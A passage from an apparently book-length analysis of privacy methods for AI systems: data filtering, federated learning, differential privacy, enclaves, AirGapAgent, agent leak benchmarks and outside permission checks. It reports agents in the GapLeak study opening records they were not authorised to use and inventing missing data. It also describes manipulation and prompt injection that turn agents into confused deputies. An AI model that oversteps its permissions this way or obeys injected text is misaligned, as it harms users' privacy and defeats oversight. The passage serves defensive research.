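Experiments can partly answer whether developers could keep a capable system ignorant of a subject. The most direct method is to remove text about the subject before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, and tested them with harmless questions on topics close to the dangerous knowledge.

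The filter checked documents against a list of 6,178 technical terms. About 8% of the documents in the main training set contained at least two of them. A strict version deleted all of these documents, while a milder version used a small language model to select which ones to delete. Even with this extra step, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The table gives the scores O'Brien and colleagues report. Guessing would score about 25% on the dangerous biology questions. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, language and common sense.

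| Training data | Dangerous biology, model sees the possible answers | Dangerous biology, model does not see them | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering brought the models down to the level of guessing when they could not see the possible answers, but removed less than half of their lead over guessing when they could. The unfiltered model did not know the subject very well either, so the results are weak evidence about a much stronger learner. General ability barely changed on average, though the strict filter lowered scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

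The ignorance was hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the biology and then been trained to suppress it.

Deleting whole documents also throws away harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens about medicine while trying to preserve biology. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the computing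 power. The models trained on token-filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one model's answer to a user described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably.

The filtered models could still recognise when text was medical. After training to refuse health questions, the best of them refused such questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. But the filtered models struggled to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A system ignorant of people might learn to refuse every question about them but be unable to tell a harmless question from an intrusive one.

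### What happens when someone supplies the missing facts

A model that never learned a subject can still use facts about it supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they received the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of forbidden topics, made the supplied text much less useful. This defence failed once the researchers also trained the models on the missing biology.

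An AI agent constantly works with text it is given, so even if it had learned nothing about people in training, it would start to learn about them as soon as it opened its user's mailbox. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a forbidden subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool.

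O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage here for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company could leave hazardous knowledge out of a model and connect the model to a database of that knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. Developers could treat personal data the same way, leaving facts about individuals out of the training data and letting operators supply the few that a task needs. Access rights would then control facts that the model could otherwise repeat from memory. This is the most practical use of filtering for Holmberg's purposes.

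### Why people are harder to filter out than biology

Neither filtering experiment tried to remove information about people from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxic language. An understanding of how people think probably belongs with the broad tendencies, because a model can pick it up from almost anything people write.

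The biology filter could leave about 92% of documents alone because they contained so few of its technical terms. A similar list for people would have to include words such as "wants", "promised" and "afraid", and would flag most writing. Even text that mentions nobody can contain information about people. A mathematics textbook, for example, shows where its author expects readers to get confused.

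A model can learn a surprising amount from stray fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. They also found that even a small increase in their filter's error rate made it considerably less effective. A stricter filter would miss less material about people, but it would remove more of the related subjects, which include history, law, economics and most of medicine. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. That would avoid the filtering problem, but the AI would lose most of what people have written about science.

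Removing facts about particular people from an AGI's training data is more realistic than removing human psychology. Names, addresses and patient numbers often have recognisable forms, and most private individuals presumably appear in few documents. Removing these facts would protect privacy but do little to prevent manipulation, because the system could still know how to flatter and frighten people.

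Such a filter would also have to be more accurate than one for biology. In tests on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' term list caught about 98% of the dangerous ones, but in one test more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Missing 2% of the papers on a virus may not matter much if a model needs many papers to learn the subject. But a single court record that slips through can contain everything a person wanted to keep private.

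## Training on personal data without collecting it

A filter keeps private facts out of a model by discarding them, but some systems have to learn from private data. A phone keyboard suggests better words if it has learned from what people type, including love letters and passwords. Holmberg proposes federated learning, which trains a shared model on people's own devices. He wants to prevent whoever controls the AI from knowing whose data trained it.

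### How federated learning works

The method comes from Google. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes training as a series of rounds. In each round, a server picks some phones at random and sends them the current model. Each phone trains its copy on the data it holds, such as text its user has typed. That data stays on the phone, which sends back only the changes to the model, known as an update. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model, which it then uses in the next round.

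The average gives more weight to phones with more data:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here *w* is the new shared model, *w*ₖ is phone *k*'s updated copy of the model, *n*ₖ is the number of training examples on that phone, and *n* is the total number of examples across all phones in the round.

Real models have millions or more adjustable numbers, but the calculation is the same for each. Suppose one of them affects how readily the keyboard suggests "later" after "see you". Its value is 0.50 when the server sends the model to three phones.

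| Phone | Training examples | Value after training on the phone | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 |
| C | 600 | 0.70 | 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42 |

The contributions add up to 0.60, which becomes the new value on every phone.

The phones have to start each round from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models that had started from different random values, the combined model performed badly.

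They called the method a direct application of data minimisation, because the server receives only what it needs to improve the model and can delete each update after using it. But they conceded that people still have to trust the server somewhat.

### What an update can reveal

An update depends on the data used to compute it, so it can reveal that data. McMahan and colleagues give a simple example in a footnote. If a model has a separate number for each word, training changes only the numbers for words the user typed, so the update shows which words those were.

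They expected attacks to be harder, though still possible, when each example changes most of a model's numbers and the update adds up many examples. But Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered training images pixel by pixel and training text word for word from the updates alone. According to *SOMP* (2026), researchers have since reconstructed entire batches of text from combined updates. *TIGER* (2026) adds that the risk may be higher than it looks where known attacks fail, because some fail for technical reasons that a better attack could overcome.

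The usual reply is secure aggregation, which gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any single one. In the example, the server needs only the total, 100 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.40 + 600 × 0.70 = 600, which it divides by the 1,000 examples. The phones can hide the three parts of this sum (60, 120 and 420) by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total.

Each pair of phones first generates a random number that the server doesn't know. One phone adds it and the other subtracts it. Say the number is 37 for A and B, 205 for A and C, and 88 for B and C:

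- Phone A sends 60 + 37 + 205 = 302.
- Phone B sends 120 − 37 + 88 = 171.
- Phone C sends 420 − 205 − 88 = 127.

The server adds these up and gets 600. Real protocols use whole numbers that start again from zero at a fixed limit, so a masked number looks completely random. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies the method to recordings of brain activity, with a limit of 2³².

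Phones often lose their connection partway through. If C drops out, the masks it shared with A and B no longer cancel, so the other phones hold pieces of C's secret key that the server can use to rebuild those masks and remove them. But if C was only slow, the server could then unmask its late message. Each phone adds an extra private mask to prevent this, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains.

Secure aggregation also assumes that most participants are honest. If A and B both told the server their numbers, it could subtract them from the sum to get C's. The sum can reveal something about a person even if everyone is honest. If only one person in a round types a rare surname, the shared model may start suggesting that surname to strangers.

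### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with this by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. It applies to a procedure *M* that involves chance, such as training a model with random noise. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

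P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same is true with *D* and *D′* swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. If ε is 2, no result can be more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely with the record as without it. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, roughly the probability that this limit fails. When both are zero, no record can affect the result, so the model cannot learn anything from the data.

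Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular letter was in the training data. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, nothing they find in the finished model can justify raising that above about 7%. If they started at 50%, they could reach 88%. These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn much less. The guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is or what else they know, so it would also hold against an AGI.

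The standard way of training a language model with this guarantee changes each training step in two places. The program first works out separately how each example would change the model (its gradient) and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, *C*. This is called clipping, and it caps the effect of any single example. The program then adds random noise before averaging:

update = (1/B) · [Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise]

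*B* is the number of examples in the batch, *g*ᵢ is the gradient for example *i*, and the noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. A larger σ adds more noise and gives a smaller ε. The noise does not grow with the batch, so it distorts the average of a large batch much less than that of a small one. In federated learning, engineers can clip each phone's whole update to protect everything it contributes.

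### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as one of its ordinary Gemma 2 models. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. The team used batches of about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise from overwhelming the training.

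The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) rather than a person. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in a blog post, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can usually supply a fact that appears in many. Someone whose home address is on fifty web pages therefore gets little protection. Sinha and McKenna agree that guarantees for each user would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom.

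The training program sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so even a document that exists only once could count several times. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies multiply ε by seven. This raises the limit from about 7.4 (e²) to about 1.2 million (e¹⁴), which is too weak to be useful.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some text.

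The privacy protection made the model much less capable. The table shows three of the reported benchmark scores for the private model, an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, and GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

| Model | School science (ARC-Easy) | Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
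| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier, which is slightly generous given its HellaSwag score. Gemma 3 is a newer design than VaultGemma, so the noise may not explain the whole gap between them.

A later independent test, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), found a similar loss. It had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, which was released before any of these articles were written, scored 39.1%. VaultGemma filled the gaps in what it had learned with false statements instead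 of leaving them blank.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, with different amounts of noise. When ε was 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. That exact threshold doesn't carry over to large models, since VaultGemma clearly learned some facts at an ε of 2, probably because its enormous batches diluted the noise. But large models still have the underlying problem, because differential privacy treats a rare side effect described in one medical article exactly like a diagnosis mentioned in one private e-mail, and an AGI meant to advance knowledge would need to learn only about the side effect.

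Developers can reduce the loss by training a model normally on public text and using differential privacy only when they fine-tune it (train it further) on private data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this leaves everything in the original training data unprotected, including any personal details the model has memorised. Fine-tuning with noise can also lower accuracy. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without noise and 31.6% with an ε of 8.

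### Confidential computing

Companies have long encrypted data in storage and on the network, but a program normally has to decrypt data to use it. As Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, a user's message is then readable in the computer's memory to anyone with privileged access to the machine. Confidential computing runs the program inside an enclave, a protected environment in which the hardware encrypts the memory and blocks outside access, even by the machine's administrators. The hardware also reports which software it is running so that customers can check it is the software they expect. The AI company Cohere claims that its new service uses confidential computing to keep customers' data unreadable to both itself and the cloud provider, but today's enclaves have known security weaknesses.

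Google has now rebuilt its federated learning around enclaves. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which the training data no longer stay on the phone. The phone encrypts the raw data and uploads them with a policy that lists the exact programs that may process them. A separate service releases the decryption keys only to those programs, only when they run in enclaves, and only for a limited time. Google publishes the policies and programs so that outsiders can inspect them.

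This is close to an access right, since it ties each piece of data to a specific use. It also lets people check what happens on the server, which the old system did not. But they have to trust the hardware to protect data that used to stay on their devices.

The new system is much faster. For a Japanese keyboard model, the old one drew on 8.5 million devices over 38 days, while the new one drew on 17.8 million in about six. Daly and colleagues also tested an English model on groups of 3.5 million devices. People typed as well with it as with the existing model, although its training used a third of the privacy budget, a measure of how much the model may reveal about any one device. So far, the largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

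### Hiding data from the company or from the AI

Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent in an enclave, and the agent's developers trained it with federated learning and differential privacy. The enclave prevents the cloud provider from seeing patients' files, but if the agent has permission to open every file, it can still read them all and could send a diagnosis to the wrong person.

Federated learning cannot supply the facts an AGI would need to make a decision about one person, such as a patient's blood test result, because averaging and noise are meant to hide any single person's data. The AGI has to get the test result at run time, and someone still has to decide which files it may open.

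*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) treats the privacy of what people send to a finished model separately from leaks of its training data. It examines 11 tools meant to protect users' messages. Close to half run the model on the user's own equipment, and the rest either remove sensitive details or use enclaves. Only removing the details hides them from the AI, because a model on a laptop or in an enclave still processes the whole message, even if no company can read it.

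Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single tool can suit every use, and that presenting one as if it does can give people a false sense of security. A company that calls an AI agent "private" creates a similar risk. It may mean only that the company can't see the data, while a user might reasonably think the agent can't see it either.

Differential privacy comes closest to hiding data from the AI itself, because a fact that appears in only one training sequence has almost no effect on the model. But as with filtering, an agent can still learn the fact later from a file it opens.

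These methods do even less to limit the harm a misaligned system could do. A model that has not memorised anyone's secrets cannot use them for blackmail unless it finds them elsewhere, but this is a small gain. Differential privacy still lets a model learn patterns that recur across many records, including how people think and what persuades them, which is the knowledge that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. None of these methods would stop an agent from transferring money or shutting down a power station.

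Confidential computing could make harm harder to catch. Operators can often catch a misbehaving agent by reading records of its actions, but an enclave that keeps operators from seeing the data inside may hide those records too. Developers could run a monitoring program inside the enclave that reports only suspicious actions, but they would have to decide in advance what counts as suspicious.

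## Agents that see only the data a task calls for

An agent that opens a user's files needs a way to tell which facts it should use. It should leave some facts alone even when they could improve the result, as with the lender and the health records. Researchers who try to build privacy limits into agents often use the theory of contextual integrity to make this distinction.

### Contextual integrity

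The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate for patients to share their physical condition but not their salary.

The theory describes a flow of information using five parameters. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation, as in this invented example of a restaurant booking.

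| Parameter | A flow most people would accept | A change that could make it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the information | The user's AI agent | The user's pharmacy |
| Who receives it | The restaurant | The user's employer |
| Whom it is about | The user | A colleague who is coming to dinner |
| What type it is | A peanut allergy | A history of depression |
| Under what conditions it flows | The restaurant uses it only to cook safely | The restaurant may sell it to advertisers |

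This makes access rights harder to write. An administrator can give an agent permission to read "health data", but whether the agent should disclose an allergy depends on who is asking and why. The theory also relies on norms, and people have had little time to form any about AI agents that read their mail.

### AirGapAgent

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, turned the theory into a design for an agent that deals with outsiders on a user's behalf. The design addresses the risk that an outsider will invent a false context, such as an emergency, to persuade the agent that sharing a private fact is now appropriate. An agent that can see all the user's data has to resist every such story. AirGapAgent divides the work between two language models, and the one that talks to outsiders never receives most of the data.

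Suppose a user asks the agent to book a table for dinner:

1. The first model, the filter, receives the task and the user's profile. It also receives a short privacy instruction, which by default tells it to share what is necessary to achieve the goal.
2. For each item in the profile, the filter decides whether the user should reveal it for this task and gives a brief reason. It might pass the user's name, phone number and peanut allergy, and hold back their medications, home address and relationship status.
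3. The second model receives the task and the items that passed. It then answers the restaurant's questions.
4. If the restaurant asks for something the filter held back, the agent can ask the user, who decides whether the request is reasonable.

Bagdasarian and colleagues write the difference as a change in what the second model receives. If *q* is the outsider's question, *t* the task and *U* all the user's data, an ordinary agent computes its answer as A(*q*, *t*, *U*). AirGapAgent computes

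A(q, t, M(t, U))

where *M* is the filter. The filter does its work without seeing *q*, so nothing the restaurant writes can change what passes. The restaurant might still fool the second model into trying to reveal the user's medications, but that model doesn't have them.

To test the design, the researchers had a language model invent 20 people, each with 26 items of personal information. Agents then answered questions about these people in settings such as a restaurant booking, a job interview and a doctor's appointment. The table shows results for an easier subset of the questions. The first two columns of figures give the share of private items the agent protected from a manipulative outsider. The last two give the share of appropriate items it correctly supplied when nobody was manipulating it.

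| Model | Protected, one model | Protected, with filter | Supplied, one model | Supplied, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

The filter helped mainly when someone tried to deceive the agent, because without manipulation the single models already protected 89% to 96% of the private items. With the filter, the agent also supplied less of the information it should have, by about 1 percentage point for GPT-4 and 10 for Gemini Ultra. On the full set of questions, with answers in the model's own words, the filtered Gemini Ultra agent protected 84% of private items from manipulation.

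These figures depend on what counts as appropriate to share. Gemini Ultra wrote the answer key, which the researchers then checked by hand. Under the key, a job applicant may reveal their holiday preferences, on the grounds that an employer has to plan shifts, but many applicants would disagree.

The filter also needed a precise task. When the researchers gave it only the general area, such as health care or recommendations, average protection fell from 97% to 69%, even without manipulation. For film recommendations, it fell from 96% to 50%. These results support the earlier objection to Holmberg's wording, since "advancing human knowledge" is a much vaguer task than "recommendations".

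### The filter has to see all the data

The second model in AirGapAgent comes close to Holmberg's ideal, but the first sees the user's whole profile. Bagdasarian and colleagues treat the agent as the sender of information and the restaurant as the receiver. They therefore judge what flows out of the AI system but not what flows into it, which concerns Holmberg most.

How much the filter helps depends on whom the user wants to keep out. It protects the user from a prying restaurant, but not from a company that runs the filter on its own servers and reads what goes in. If the worry is the AI itself, the filter model still has access to all of the user's data. It is less dangerous than an ordinary agent because it has no contact with outsiders and can only pass items to the second model. But a misaligned filter could still pass items that help a plan of its own, or hold back facts that people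 need for a good decision.

Developers could use a small, simple model to filter the data that a more capable system sees. Bagdasarian and colleagues suggest exploring smaller, dedicated filters, partly to strengthen privacy. But deciding what data a task needs takes judgement, and a model simple enough to trust with all the data may have too little judgement to filter it well.

When data are labelled, the filter may not need to read them. A model could choose items by labels such as "driving licence number" and "allergies", and an ordinary program could copy the chosen items. Emails don't have such labels, so something has to read each message to find out whether it mentions, for example, a miscarriage.

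Including a mailbox in the user's data, *U*, also weakens the protection against manipulation. AirGapAgent's guarantee depends on *U* being trustworthy, but strangers can send e-mail, and a message written to mislead the filter would reach it as part of *U*.

### How often web agents reveal too much

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on longer texts that mix the facts a task needs with private details it doesn't. Its 246 tasks take place on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab, and each comes with an invented chat, e-mail or set of notes. In one, the agent has to comment on a colleague's code after reading a chat that also mentions somebody's upcoming absence. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had leaked any of the unneeded private details by including them in anything it typed into the site.

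The researchers ran six models, first with ordinary instructions and then with a prompt that explained what information counts as sensitive and showed examples of leaving it out.

| Model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy prompt | Tasks completed | With privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
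| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

These agents leaked data without anyone trying to trick them. Most leaks happened when an agent had to write something long, especially a Reddit post. One user asked for an anonymous post seeking advice about a son's health and the family's relationships, and the agent pasted in the private chat, which included the couple's names and the wife's employer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their leak rates are a poor guide to current agents.

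Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried filtering the text with GPT-4o before the agent saw it. This cut GPT-4o's leaks from 36% to 14%, which they considered unsatisfactory because the privacy prompt did better. The filter missed many more private details than AirGapAgent's results might suggest, probably because it had to pick facts out of running text. But the comparison doesn't show that a prompt is safer, because an agent with a privacy prompt still has all the private details. AirGapAgent's single models had similar instructions and still gave up most of theirs to a manipulative outsider.

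The researchers also asked five of the models directly whether it was acceptable to share the irrelevant details, and concluded that such questions make models look more careful than they are. But they apparently compared the answers with the wrong scores, which match their figures for completed tasks rather than for avoided leaks. When the answers are compared with the leak rates, the conclusion clearly holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini gave the careful answer 89% of the time but avoided a leak in only 54% of tasks. Both Llama models avoided leaks more often than they gave the careful answer.

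### Rewriting what an agent sends

An agent can disclose private facts without writing anything its user would recognise as a message. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that information can also leak through database queries, stored memories and requests to tools. For example, if a user asks for the weather forecast near their oncologist's office, the agent might send the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital, even though the service needs only the city.

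Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, measured how often agents include unnecessary private data in tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. They gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls included such data. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

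ToolMinimize is a program that intercepts each call before it leaves. It looks for private data, mostly with fixed patterns and lists, and checks which fields the tool requires. It can then delete a detail, make it vaguer, shorten it or replace it with a harmless substitute. To measure the result, Li and Xu calculate a privacy cost for each call:

cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the program replaces them with "New York, NY", the total is 0.

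In a test on 307 calls from three models, ToolMinimize reduced the total measured exposure of private data by 81% to 92%, depending on the model, but this counts only the data it detected. In its basic form, it found about 44% of direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and anything it missed went out unchanged. It also treats the body of an e-mail as necessary, so it leaves in an irrelevant remark about losing a job. An optional step has a language model check such text item by item, which again shows the private details to another model.

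Li and Xu report that every rewritten call remained valid, meaning it still had the fields they had marked as necessary. When they ran 20 tasks from start to finish on simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the program had removed the addresses. A map service needs the destination's address to give directions, even when that address is sensitive, such as a clinic's.

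The basic version of ToolMinimize avoids one problem with AirGapAgent by reading the data with ordinary code instead of a second AI. But the agent has already seen all the data by the time that code runs. ToolMinimize therefore protects people from the companies behind the tools but does almost nothing to limit what a misaligned agent knows.

### When agents go looking for missing data

All these methods assume that an agent with less data will make do with what it has. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a website asks for something the user hasn't provided. The study used three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to a browser) and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents had to apply for a job, return a purchase, book a trip and fill in a medical form.

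In the main test, each agent received a summary that contained everything it needed except one item. That item was in more sensitive records, such as an account's order history, which the agent could open but the user had not authorised for the task. The websites also encouraged agents to give more information than necessary.

Agents in all three frameworks opened unauthorised records. The researchers gave each completed task two scores from 0 to 100%, one for how much sensitive information the agent had submitted about the user and one for how much it had submitted about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions. The scores averaged 36% and 39% respectively. These averages measure how much the agents disclosed, not how many runs had a leak.

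Supplying the missing item reduced disclosure by more than half overall. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 handled the product return, its score for information about the user was 58% with the item missing and zero with a complete summary. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened most of the sensitive account pages in that task whether or not the item was missing. In the travel task, several models disclosed more when their summary was complete. Cheong and colleagues think this is because the agents no longer had to deal with the missing item and paid more attention to the website's suggestions.

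In the job application, three models made up the missing e-mail address in every run. This protected the user's records, but a real employer would have had no way to reply.

The researchers then told the agents which sources they could use and told them to leave unavailable fields blank. Agents completed the task without any unauthorised disclosure in 23% of runs, up from 10%. Overall task completion fell from 53% to 30%, although elsewhere the paper gives 41% as the starting figure. On the medical form, these instructions stopped the disclosures entirely, but agents still opened sensitive records and learned the private facts in them.

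A separate model that checked each form just before submission worked better. In tests with three of the models, it removed optional answers that the agent could not have taken from the authorised summary. This lowered the average score for information about the user from 32% to 1%, and for other people from 44% to 1%, without reducing the number of completed tasks. The checker could not remove private facts that GPT-5.4 had put into required fields. Like a user's approval of the finished form, the check also came too late to stop the agent from reading the records.

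### What this means for withholding data from an AGI

Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation and least privilege are necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence that least privilege is insufficient is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because their agents could still open the forbidden records. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, the agents would not have had that access. They were instead instructed to behave as if they didn't have it, and that instruction failed. The next section therefore covers permissions enforced outside the model.

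The experiment is still a serious problem for Holmberg, who treats withholding data as the cautious choice. A system trying to finish a task has a reason to look for whatever data it lacks. If someone withholds an order number to protect a customer's privacy, an agent may read the customer's whole order history, including payment details, to find it. Giving the agent the number would then have been less intrusive. A more capable system would presumably know more places to look. A later section describes an agent that went past a refusal on a Medicare statistics portal in 2026, which suggests that the problem is not confined to web forms.

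A system that treats a missing permission as an obstacle to get around could also treat limits on its spending or its control of machinery that way, causing harm unrelated to anyone's private life.

One remedy is to give the agent everything the task needs. When the summaries were complete and the websites did not encourage extra disclosure, agents completed 83% of tasks and made no unauthorised disclosures in those they completed. But users can't foresee every question a website will ask, and a dishonest website can always add another. Developers would also have to reward an agent for stopping to ask the user, or for handing back an unfinished form, when the only other option is to open a record it was told to leave alone.

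## Permission systems that the AI cannot change

A permission system either keeps the data out of the agent's reach or has a separate program check each request before it takes effect. It does not rely on instructions, which often failed with Cheong's agents.

### Telling a model and stopping it

A company can instruct an agent to stay out of its payroll files. A well-trained model will usually comply, but nobody can prove that it always will. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

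In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review research on how to decide whether to allow an agent's action. They accept that training a model to ignore unauthorised instructions is a useful first filter. But they want a system outside the model to make the final decision, because a model complies only with some probability and leaves no record of the rule it applied. They add that AI systems sometimes learn to score well in training while defeating the purpose of the score. An outside check matters a great deal for a misaligned AGI, because without one, a model that has learned the wrong goal would decide whether to allow its own actions.

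The company could instead leave the payroll files unconnected, or withhold the password from the agent. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, "regardless of the agent's reasoning or evasion sophistication". Withholding access is therefore one of the few limits likely to carry over to an AGI. But an agent without the payroll files can't answer an employee's question about a payslip. Most useful agents need some access, and something has to control how they use it.

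### How an outside check works

A typical check has four steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some details (its arguments), such as "read file" and "holiday policy".
2. The software that runs the agent sends the call to a separate program instead of carrying it out.
3. That program compares the name and arguments with a written policy.
4. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

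The checking program is ordinary code, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same verdict, no matter how persuasive the text the agent has read. For this to work, the agent must not have permission to edit the policy or the program. The check must also cover every route to the data, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a permission check, from beside the model to inside the service that holds the data. A check beside the model can take the user's task into account, but it misses any call that doesn't pass through it. A check inside the service is much harder to bypass, but often it can identify only whose account the agent is using. For example, a bank can verify the agent's login without knowing what the customer asked for. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several checks in different places.

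Agents that operate a browser are harder to check, because their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. A rule against clicking a certain point on the screen is unreliable because the page can change. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, which show what a click would do, such as post a comment.

### The confused deputy

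A program with broad permissions can be dangerous even if it isn't malicious, because someone with fewer permissions may be able to get it to use its permissions for them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The program is the deputy, and it is confused about whose authority it is using.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home with two AI agents. One searches the web and comes from an unvetted outside supplier. The other controls the front-door lock. The search agent doesn't have permission to open the door, but it can ask the lock agent to open it. The lock agent does so because it has permission and never checks whether the request came from the householder.

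A document can mislead an agent in the same way. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. If the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, the bank may receive a payment order with a valid login. The bank cannot tell that the user asked only for a summary.

One defence is to record where each request came from and refuse sensitive actions that trace back to an untrusted source. Another is to give agents no general rights of their own. Whoever makes a request must then supply the specific right it needs, so a search agent with no right to open the door cannot get another agent to open it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies the second defence throughout.

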